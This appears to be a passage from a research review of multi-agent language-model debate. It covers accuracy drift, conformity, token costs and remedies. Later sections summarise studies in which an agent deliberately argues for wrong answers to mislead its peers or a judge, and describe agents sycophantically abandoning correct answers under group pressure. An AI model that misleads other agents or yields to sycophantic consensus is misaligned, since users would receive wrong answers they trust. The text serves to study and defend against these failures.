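| Ethical judgements (ETHICS) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 45.4 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 6.1 | 11.8 | 44.7 |

On all ten tasks, more debates ended with a worse answer than with a better one. The high figures for translation and summaries matter less than the smaller ones for questions with fixed answers, because an automatic measure scores translations and summaries by their similarity to a reference, and a small rewording is enough to lower the score. On MMLU-Pro, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, a net loss of 52 out of 1,119, or 4.6 percentage points.

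Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress in 60, unhelpful feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis, in 43. Agents that had run out of new arguments repeated one another or proposed small changes that made the solution worse. The experiment's design encourages this, because the agents had to continue to the seventh round even though they first agreed within two rounds in 99% of the debates. Many practical systems stop once the agents agree, so the results are better evidence against long debates than against debate in general.

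Becker and colleagues tried to repair drifting debates. A detector model compared each solution with the previous one and raised an alarm if the new one seemed worse. The system then either repeated the round or added a fourth agent to give advice. The detector caught 57% of drifting cases on MMLU-Pro, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Repeating the round reduced the average loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. With the smaller Qwen2-7B, advice reduced the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08.

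Even the better of these results only brings accuracy back to its level after the first round, so a user could have stopped there. Becker and colleagues object that stopping early gives up the improvements that some debates make later. But unless the user can reliably recognise those debates in advance, continuing also means accepting the larger number that get worse.

### What extra agents bring

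The evidence on group size is more mixed. Several studies in Tillmann's review found that three or four agents worked best, and one found a modest decline from two agents to four. In others, accuracy kept rising as agents were added, up to seven in Du and colleagues' arithmetic tests and up to 20 in a system that adapts the links between agents to the task. Another study found a clear gain from three agents to five but little further gain up to nine.

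These results come from different tasks and layouts, so they need not contradict one another. Gains from adding agents also don't show that the agents benefit from talking, since larger groups have more answers to vote on. One of the studies found steady but modest gains with up to 40 agents that did not debate.

One system in the review connected more than a thousand agents by strictly limiting how much of the conversation each one received. Its performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each doubling of the group added about the same improvement. In a debate where every agent reads all the others, each doubling also almost quadruples the total amount of text the agents read.

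### Fewer links, summaries and selective debate

A debate uses fewer tokens if each agent reads only some of the others' answers. In the earlier example, ten agents read 44,000 tokens instead of 128,000 if each reads its own answer and those of two neighbours. The total then grows in proportion to the number of agents, as long as the number of neighbours stays the same. Choi and colleagues' sparse debates scored within about a point of their fully connected ones, so agents seem to lose little by reading fewer answers, though neither kind of debate scored higher than a vote.

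The GroupDebate method divides the agents into smaller groups, which debate internally and exchange summaries. Suppose two groups of five debate for two rounds, a further model call summarises each group's answers in 400 tokens, and all ten agents read both summaries before answering again. The agents and summarisers together read 60,400 tokens, less than half as many as in the full debate. But a summary may leave out the one argument that would have corrected the other group.

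Debate can also be reserved for questions that seem to need it. The LASE system in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, answers alone.
2. A program looks at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. If the model was confident of every token, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a second agent attacks the solution, and the leader revises it.
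4. If the leader is still uncertain, another agent offers hints, and then an "expert" agent may give advice. The process ends as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough.

The table compares LASE with a single agent, a vote over seven answers and a two-round debate between three agents. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per question. MATH level 5 contains only the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and GSM-Symbolic consists of reworded school problems.

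| Model and test | Single agent | Vote over seven | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0%, 700 | 86.4%, 5,200 | 74.8%, 11,800 | 87.2%, 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH level 5 | 55.7%, 1,000 | 56.7%, 7,400 | 56.0%, 20,300 | 57.1%, 1,800 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4%, 400 | 91.2%, 2,600 | 88.6%, 5,600 | 93.4%, 400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 73.0%, 1,000 | 73.8%, 7,300 | 73.8%, 16,100 | 74.2%, 1,800 |
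| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH level 5 | 79.8%, 1,600 | 84.7%, 11,700 | 86.4%, 29,100 | 86.6%, 2,600 |

LASE's accuracy is close to that of voting, with a lead on MATH-500 of only four problems with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1 mini. Its token saving is much clearer, since it used about a sixth to a quarter as many tokens as voting and at most about a ninth as many as debate. When five LASE runs voted on MATH-500 with Gemini, they reached 88.0%, eight problems more than the ordinary vote, with about as many tokens.

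Oddly, GPT-4.1 mini did better on the hardest MATH problems than on MATH-500, which also includes easy ones. The models were prompted to give a plain number, although many MATH answers are fractions or formulas, so the marking may have rejected some correct answers. The experiments also lack an important baseline, a vote held only on the uncertain questions, which would show whether the saving comes from the debate or just from skipping easy questions.

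LASE's main weakness is that it misses the model's confident mistakes. On MATH-500, about one in seven answers was wrong even when the model had given every token a probability of at least 99%, and LASE accepts such answers without debate. The paper defends this as a deliberate trade-off, arguing that the agents run on the same model and share its blind spots, so a debate would often end with the helpers endorsing the leader's mistake. If that is right, selective debate saves money on easy questions but does not catch the errors that users are least likely to suspect.

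In other cases the leader was uncertain and acknowledged the flaw when a helper found it, but still failed to work out the right answer. LASE also saves fewer tokens with weaker models because they are uncertain more often. With Llama-3-8B, it used 4.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, but still fewer than a vote.

### Which tasks gain from larger teams

Two studies help explain when extra agents are worth adding. Both cover teams that divide up the work as well as debate.

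In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks that require many steps and tool use. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, equal agents debated and reached a joint decision. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results.

| Task | Single agent (%) | Debating team (%) | Team with coordinator (%) |
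|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

The financial questions can be divided into parts. One agent can read company filings while another searches the news, so the team covers more material than one agent. Crafting an object, by contrast, takes a few steps that each depend on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

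Teams also rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each combination included only 20 tasks. The office tasks in the table are an exception, since debate raised the average there even though it was already high. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

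The study's measurements agree with the token calculation. Its fitted formula implies that ten agents take roughly three times as many turns as five, though the main experiments used at most four. Kim and colleagues say that all systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 23.9 for debating teams, even though the two had almost equal overall success rates. Both statements can be true only if the budget excluded some of the text, perhaps the messages between agents, so the comparison probably favors the teams.

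Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured speed instead of accuracy. They compared teams of up to five agents with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* workers can speed it up by at most

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Five agents can finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast if 90% of it can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. On programming tasks, teams gained most where the parts were independent. On highly sequential tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

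Teams that had to divide the work themselves did worse than teams with assigned work. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for the assigned teams, and their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4. Agents overwrote one another's files or started on parts whose prerequisites were missing. Mieczkowski and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar contrast in current models, which work well when they use one another as tools but have trouble working as equals without a clear hierarchy.

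Debating agents are equals too, but they avoid some of these problems because the protocol sets the speaking order and they have no shared files to overwrite. They also lack the main advantage of a team, which is dividing the work. Every agent answers the same question, so extra agents don't shorten anyone's work and are worthwhile only if they improve accuracy.

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to GPT-6.1 Sol, a current OpenAI model. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system organised in phases solved 78%. Each improvement is only five problems, but the total gain of ten is unlikely to be due to luck. The phased system explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer, so its success is evidence more for organised search and checking than for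 open discussion between equals.

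## Why groups of agents agree on wrong answers

In an ordinary debate, no agent is assigned to check the answers. The procedure depends on the agents sharing what they know, so that a correct step found by one reaches the others. But agents can also agree without sharing what they know, and the final vote looks the same in both cases.

A group can return a wrong answer for three reasons. Agents with similar training may share an error, so none of them has the right answer. An agent that does have it may give it up merely because the others disagree (conformity). Or an agent may still have the right answer at the end of the debate, but the final vote or judge selects a wrong one.

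### How common each cause is

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) compares the majority answer among copies of one model before they read any messages with their final answer after debate, on 200 questions. The initial majority was right on 152 questions, and the debate overturned it on 6 of them. It was wrong on the other 48, and the debate corrected 5. Accuracy therefore fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. On 43 of the 49 questions with a wrong final answer, the majority was already wrong before the debate.

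Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates from their benchmark by hand. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which the paper calls "collective delusion". In 17, a correct answer came up during the debate but the final step missed it. In the other 18, an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus, or the debate became repetitive or lost the required format. With only 100 cases, the 65% could be off by nearly ten points either way. The label also doesn't prove that the debate caused the error, because agents that start from the same wrong assumption will confirm one another anyway.

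The final vote caused a larger share of the errors in mixed teams. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions. The majority vote was wrong on about 450 of them. The outvoted agent had the right answer on 175 of those, and no agent had it on the remaining 275 or so, so even in these teams a better voting method could not have corrected most of the errors.

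### Why similar agents keep the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a theory of how this happens. They suppose that a model first infers an underlying concept from the question, such as a rule or a fact, and then writes an answer that expresses it. The other agents' messages serve as further evidence about the concept. If *x* is the question, *z*₁ … *zₙ* are the messages from the last round and *θ* is a possible concept, the probability that an agent writes the new answer *z*′ is

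*P*(*z*′ | *x*, *z*₁ … *zₙ*) ∝ Σ_θ [ *P*(*z*′ | *θ*) *P*(*x* | *θ*) *P*(*θ*) × Π*ⱼ* *P*(*zⱼ* | *θ*) ]

All of these probabilities are the agent's own. The terms before the multiplication sign describe what the agent would write without reading the other agents' messages, and the product after the sign represents the influence of those messages.

Take the question 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 again, and suppose there are only two concepts, "multiply first" and "work from left to right". On its own, an agent gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of multiplying first. If a message that works from left to right is twice as likely under the second concept, each such message halves those odds. After three messages the odds are 1 to 2, and after six they are 1 to 16. A single strong argument, one that is a hundred times as likely under "multiply first", could still bring the odds back to about 6 to 1.

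Estornell and Liu derive three main results:

1. If all the agents are identical, the probability that a round changes the group's most likely concept approaches zero as the group grows. Once every agent answers from one concept, the new answers fit that concept best, so the next round infers it again.
2. If more and more messages share a concept, that concept alone eventually determines the next answer. The minority's messages no longer have any influence, and neither does the question.
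3. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. An agent has a misconception if a wrong concept seems to it to explain most questions of some kind better than the true concept does.

The results rest on the strong assumption that the question and the messages affect an agent's answer only through the concept it settles on. As a result, the formula counts every message as separate evidence, even if the messages come from copies of one model with the same flaw, or from agents that have all just read the same text. An agent that recognised that six copies of one mistake are closer to one observation than to six would lower its odds in the example only to 2 to 1. The theory therefore describes agents that fail to discount repetition. Its first two results also concern very large groups, whereas most debates have three to six agents, and these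 results apply equally whether the majority is right or wrong.

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the messages between rounds. Diversity pruning passes on only the messages that differ most from one another, which reduces the effect of repetition. Quality pruning passes on the messages closest to the question. Misconception refutation asks a model to list the errors in each message, refute them and correct the message with as few changes as possible. The paper proves that each change helps, but the proofs require exact probabilities over concepts, which nobody can compute. The experiments instead use sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which can show that two texts are alike but not that an answer is right.

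The experiments combined all three changes in debates between six agents over ten rounds, using GPT-3.5 and three small open models. Across 28 combinations of team and benchmark, accuracy averaged four points higher than with the protocol of Du and colleagues. The largest gain was 15 points, for copies of Llama 3 on arithmetic, and the worst result was a loss of one point. Some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. Refutation needs several extra model calls per agent, and the main comparison does not include a vote using the same amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from the extra calls.

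### How much of the convergence is conformity

To measure conformity, researchers need to know how often agents would have changed their answers without seeing other agents' responses. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well.

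Agents changed 37% of their answers when they only reconsidered them. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to another agent's answer when they saw the other agents' answers without any reasons. Because they had no reasons to weigh, these switches are conformity in the strict sense. The table shows how the changes affected accuracy.

| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
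|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning too | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. This is plausible because another agent's answer is some evidence even without an explanation. The last row does not support the view that agents' reasons are what improve answers, although a difference of 20 answers could be due to chance.

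On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after the full exchange. But the group's vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases, because the exchange turned 107 wrong votes into right ones and 107 right votes into wrong ones. The full procedure also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

Agents often had no right answer to adopt. Of those that were wrong and kept their answer after reconsidering, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. Hao and colleagues then wrote the answers of four peers themselves and varied how many were right. One right peer helped little, raising an agent's accuracy from 5.6% with none to 14.0%, but accuracy reached 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three.

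Models also adopt a wrong answer more often when it comes with a plausible explanation. On questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when no explanation was given and 87% of the time when a plausible one was. The corresponding figures were 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These newer models look harder to mislead, but the test favours them because its questions were selected for GPT-4o's weaknesses.

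Hao and colleagues tried to reduce switching by prompting the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to change their answers to think for themselves. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. When they used the answer key to select agents that were right but at high risk of switching, a similar prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Real systems usually have no way to identify those agents.

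### The logic puzzles and the 3.6% figure

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* examines the same pressure in puzzles where every step has a known answer. In each puzzle, the agents use several characters' statements to work out who is a knight, a knave or a spy. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. In the standard setting, three agents running on different models first solve the puzzle alone. They then discuss one character at a time, each revising its view of that character, and finally vote on every character's role.

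The study varied the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents could see one another's stated confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle, and the puzzle's size. In a regression on 745 observations, the accuracy of the first answers was the strongest predictor of final accuracy. Final accuracy was also higher with larger teams, smaller puzzles, and enough initial disagreement that there was no clear majority. The order of discussion, visible confidence and a second pass had no significant effect. The result for team size is hard to interpret because the fourth agent was always the strongest one available.

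Debate raised the agents' average accuracy from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight. But the agents used many more calls per puzzle in debate than for their first answers, and the controlled comparisons do not include a vote that used as many calls.

A right minority can prevail only if some member of the wrong majority changes its answer. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time if they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% if they ran on GPT-5-mini. The rate was 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the standard team. Agents that began in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Switches from a wrong majority to the right answer were fairly rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

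Other papers have misread the 3.6% figure. He and colleagues cite it as a sign that agents abandon their correct judgements, but it concerns agents that started out wrong. It measures how often one weak model, in one mixed-strength team, abandoned a wrong majority's answer. It may also include discussions in which all three agents were wrong and there was no right minority to follow.

### What gets lost between agents

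In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) count more directly how often correct minorities change a group's answer. They ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models. Across six datasets, correct minorities changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%, so they succeeded about three times in ten. They succeeded nearly half the time on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, but about 6% of the time on ethical judgements.

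In the same debates, a third of wrong majorities recovered and fewer than a tenth of right majorities collapsed, so the groups became more accurate overall. But at most 28% of the recoveries could have come from an agent that was right at the start. The rest must have had another cause, such as new evidence or agents reconsidering their answers. Access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-document questions. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed right minorities more often.

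Pitre and colleagues also compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of each. Premature agreement occurred in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. A misreading of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. These labels partly reflect the outcome, since early agreement on a right answer is unlikely to look premature.

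Reasoning errors were most common in the first round, before the agents had read one another's answers. In the second round, these errors decreased and consensus failures increased. After a premature agreement, agents were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result. Pitre and colleagues caution that the order of these events does not establish that one caused another.

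In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), disagreement disappeared even faster. One round removed almost all of it, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A separate verification vote corrected errors when held before the debate but none when held after it. Chen and colleagues' proposition about discarded disagreements describes this loss. The result suggests that a system should check its answers before the agents discuss them.

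Failures of communication and checking also occur outside debate. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) list similar problems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of agent teams in general.

### When to overrule the majority

If at least one agent still gives the right answer at the end of a debate, a better method of choosing the final answer can recover it. In the debates of He and colleagues, the three agents split two to one on 686 questions. The outvoted agent was right about a quarter of the time, but always choosing its answer would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

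He and colleagues instead trained a small statistical classifier to spot the exceptions. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority introduced new arguments. The classifier overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, a net gain of 30 questions or 1.7 points. GPT-4o did worse when it judged the same debates. It corrected 70 wrong answers but replaced 94 right ones with wrong ones, a net loss of 1.4 points. He and colleagues suspect that the judge misses the same errors as the debaters.

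The reported gain is modest and probably slightly overstated. He et al. chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using the same answers they scored the method on. With one threshold for all six datasets, the gain falls to 1.1 points. More than a third of the net gain comes from GSM8K, where a missing or mistaken calculation is easy to spot. All 11 changes the classifier made there were correct.

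### Regulating who reads whom

Other remedies intervene before the vote. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a program measures after each round how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One small trained network then selects which of the other answers each agent reads, and another adjusts the randomness of each agent's next answer. The language models stay unchanged. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per question for agents using Qwen3-8B, over four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of other questions.

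| Method | Mathematics | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2%, 4,500 | 68.2%, 3,000 |
| Self-consistency, 16 answers | 66.6%, 23,700 | 66.9%, 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3%, 33,500 | 65.5%, 24,300 |
| Regulated debate | 72.3%, 10,900 | 73.7%, 7,600 |

The method beat both kinds of voting by more than five points and used fewer tokens than self-consistency, which is unusually good for a debate method. Its networks had trained on only one dataset of each kind, so the gains on the other datasets show that it can carry over to new questions. The comparison still favours the method somewhat, because the networks learned from questions with known answers and could adjust the randomness of the output, which may have helped apart from any effect on conformity. But removing the network that selects what agents read hurt performance most, which supports the idea that agents benefit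 from seeing less of one another's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method beat ordinary debate by 13.3 points on mathematics and 6.6 on other questions, though that test did not compare it with voting.

### Training on uncertainty

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Value of Variance* that unstable debates tend to fail. Their measure of the group's uncertainty combines the spread of answers, final disagreement and dependence on single agents. On GSM8K, it averaged 0.67 in failed debates and 0.09 in successful ones. They therefore retrain the debating models, rewarding agents for keeping their answers, agreeing with one another, reaching a clear group decision and getting the answer right.

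With five different models, accuracy rose after training from 68.4% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 71.8% to 88.7% on TruthfulQA and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA. These are the largest gains of any remedy here, but the starting accuracy on GSM8K was strangely low. One of the five models was Qwen3-8B, which scored 91.5% on GSM8K on its own when Wu and colleagues tested it. The two studies used different prompts, but the trained group seems to have done little better than one of its members alone. Training with known answers can also improve a model without any debate, and the main experiments do not compare the group with a single trained model.

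Three of the four rewards are a concern because they favour stability or agreement whether or not the answer is right. The *Diagnostic Study of LLM Multi-Agent Debates* warns that optimising for consensus makes matters worse when the consensus comes from sycophancy or one agent's dominance. Low uncertainty also doesn't indicate a right answer in debates like those in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, where the wrong decisions were unanimous too. Tang and colleagues' mixed team, however, may have stayed divided longer on questions it got wrong.

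Removing any one of the three rewards for agreement and stability lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4 to 8 points, so these rewards seem to help when training also rewards correct answers. None of the reported tests removed the reward for correct answers, so they don't show how the method would perform on questions without known answers, where only the other three rewards would remain.

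## What a weak or misleading participant does to a debate

Most of the groups discussed so far consisted of honest agents of similar ability. In practice, a group may include a much weaker model, a model given a false document, or a model whose operator wants the group to answer incorrectly.

### Weaker members

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested ten combinations of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, these models scored 74.8%, 57.0% and 41.6% on CommonsenseQA, and ranked in the same order on MMLU and GSM8K. The table shows the accuracy of each group's vote before and after two exchanges, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

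| Group | CommonsenseQA: before / after (%) | MMLU: before / after (%) | GSM8K: before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 / 74.8 | 81.4 / 82.2 | 94.0 / 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 / 74.0 | 82.6 / 81.0 | 93.6 / 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 / 72.4 | 82.8 / 80.8 | 93.4 / 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 / 58.6 | 61.6 / 57.8 | 87.6 / 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 / 50.2 | 51.8 / 43.6 | 82.6 / 75.8 |
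| One of each | 66.6 / 65.4 | 57.8 / 63.4 | 86.8 / 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups of agents on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The largest loss was 12 points on MMLU, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

The paper emphasises that groups lost accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost about seven to eight points on every task, which is good evidence for this claim. When GPT-4o-mini had the majority, the losses were at most 2.2 points, within the margin of error. Three Llama agents also lost three to four points with no weaker model present, so Mistral accounts for only about half of the mixed group's loss.

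Overall, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it, and some that kept theirs in the first exchange gave it up in the second. Promising agents a reward for correct answers did not make them give up right answers less often.

In other experiments, a weaker member did almost no harm. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three copies of a model with a different model and measured how well the two remaining copies did after one exchange. In three pairings on mathematics, the replacement was 3.5 to 9.7 points less accurate than the model it joined, but the remaining copies still did half a point better on average than they would have without it. On multi-step factual questions, a replacement that was 10.8 points weaker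 raised the rate of correction by 9.7 points and the rate of subversion by 9.3, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Mistral was 15 to 42 points less accurate than Llama, depending on the task. A weak member may therefore do serious damage only when it is far less accurate than the others, although the two studies also used different models and prompts.

### A bad voter and a bad speaker

In an independent vote, a bad participant controls only its own vote. In a debate, it can also change everyone else's.

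Suppose five honest agents choose between two answers, and each is right with probability 0.8. Their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. Now replace one of them with an agent that always votes for the wrong answer. The group is right only if at least three of the four honest agents are:

0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.410 + 0.410 = 0.819

The bad vote decides the result only when the other four agents split two to two, which happens 15.4% of the time.

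If the agents debate first, the bad agent may also persuade some of the honest agents that were right. The table shows the effect of this persuasion if nothing else changes during the debate.

| Right agents that the bad agent persuades | Accuracy of each honest agent | Accuracy of the group's vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 81.9% |
| 10% | 72% | 68.7% |
| 25% | 60% | 47.5% |

Honest agents can also correct one another, which would offset some of the loss. But in this example, agents with the right answer outnumber those with the wrong one by four to one. If the bad agent persuades a quarter of those who were right, the honest agents have to correct everyone who started out wrong just to return to 81.9%.

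In the results of *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, including a Mistral agent also lowered accuracy more after debate than in a vote on first answers. When Mistral replaced one of three Llama agents, average accuracy over the three tasks fell by 6.5 points in the vote and 10.3 points after debate. When it replaced one of three GPT-4o-mini agents, the drops were 0.1 and 1.7 points.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one, two or all three agents in a debate a false passage relevant to the question. No agent was meant to deceive. The baseline was a vote over three independent answers, with the same number of agents reading the passage.

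With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgement, it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models tested. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's, but that agent disagreed with the group more often. They adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

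When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. Debate can sometimes correct a misinformed majority, which a vote cannot do. The advantage of voting therefore depends on most participants being correctly informed. Still, debates in which all three agents had read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not. These debates used the passages that judges had confirmed as misleading, so the average false passage would probably do less harm.

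### Members that mislead on purpose

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had one of three agents defend a wrong answer. All three ran on the same model. The table shows how the accuracy of the group's vote changed between the first answers and the end of the debate.

| Model | TruthfulQA (points) | MMLU (points) | Medical questions (points) | Legal questions (points) |
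|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

The first result already includes the misleading agent's wrong vote, so these changes reflect the effect of its arguments. GPT-3.5 lost about 24 points of accuracy on average, while GPT-4o lost almost nothing. In further tests on TruthfulQA, groups did not recover even after nine rounds. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy during the debate as smaller ones.

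Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied how a misleading participant affects a model judge. One agent explained a true answer, another defended a false one, and the judge chose between them without any rebuttals. In each debate, the same model played all three roles. The study used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The measure of the judge's error divides its total confidence in wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all verdicts, so confident mistakes count for more. A judge that is wrong on two questions with confidence 0.9 and right on eight with confidence 0.6 scores 1.8 / 6.6, or 27%, although only 20% of its verdicts are wrong.

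Most judges made the fewest confident mistakes when each side had 90 to 120 words. Even the smaller models wrote false arguments that won, and the judges were often confident in those verdicts. But the false answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, so a judge may have believed some of them before reading either argument. The two sides were also given different style instructions. The experiment shows that these judges were unreliable, but not how many of their errors came from persuasion.

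A capable participant can do more damage than a weak one. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues tested groups of models on 262 hard mathematics problems. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B ended the debate with 42% accuracy. When GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, replaced one copy and argued honestly, the two remaining copies reached 71%. When it argued for wrong answers, their accuracy fell to 22%.

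In later experiments, misleading newcomers that were weaker than the group caused almost no extra subversion in the first exchange, while stronger ones raised it by about ten points. But after four exchanges on multi-step factual questions, the group had lost 4.5 points with a weaker misleading model and 9.5 with a misleading copy of its own model.

### Current models

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates with several models, including GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. Five agents answered questions and read one another's responses once, and then another copy of the model being tested read the final responses and decided. In the hardest test, three of the five agents argued for the same wrong answer. This overturned 28.3% of the answers that the group got right without interference with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra.

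Three of the five votes were for the wrong answer, so a majority vote would have returned it almost every time. The deciding model must have weighed the evidence or relied on its own knowledge. This supports the finding that counting votes works badly when most participants are unreliable. The result doesn't show that the exchange helped, because a model could also weigh five independent answers.

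At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. If the bad agent in the earlier example persuaded agents with the right answer at that rate, the group's accuracy would fall only from 81.9% to 77.8%. But honest agents can also abandon a right answer without adopting the wrong one. In one published debate, two started with the right film title and ended by calling the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous.

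The samples are small. The percentages correspond to about 15 of 53 right answers lost with GPT-4o, 4 of 58 with GPT-5 and 2 of 61 with GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues also tested a single misleading GPT-4o agent under two headings, "colluding" and "independent", which should be equivalent because a single agent has nobody to collude with. The losses were 14.8% and 7.5%, so differences of several points may be chance. The fall in losses from GPT-4o to the newer models is larger than that, so newer models do seem harder to mislead, although they may also argue less effectively for answers they know to be false.

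### Defences

The simplest defence is a warning. Amayuelas and colleagues told agents that one participant might try to mislead them, which helped most models but not all. Becker and colleagues added one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable. This raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote and in which every agent had read a false passage. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

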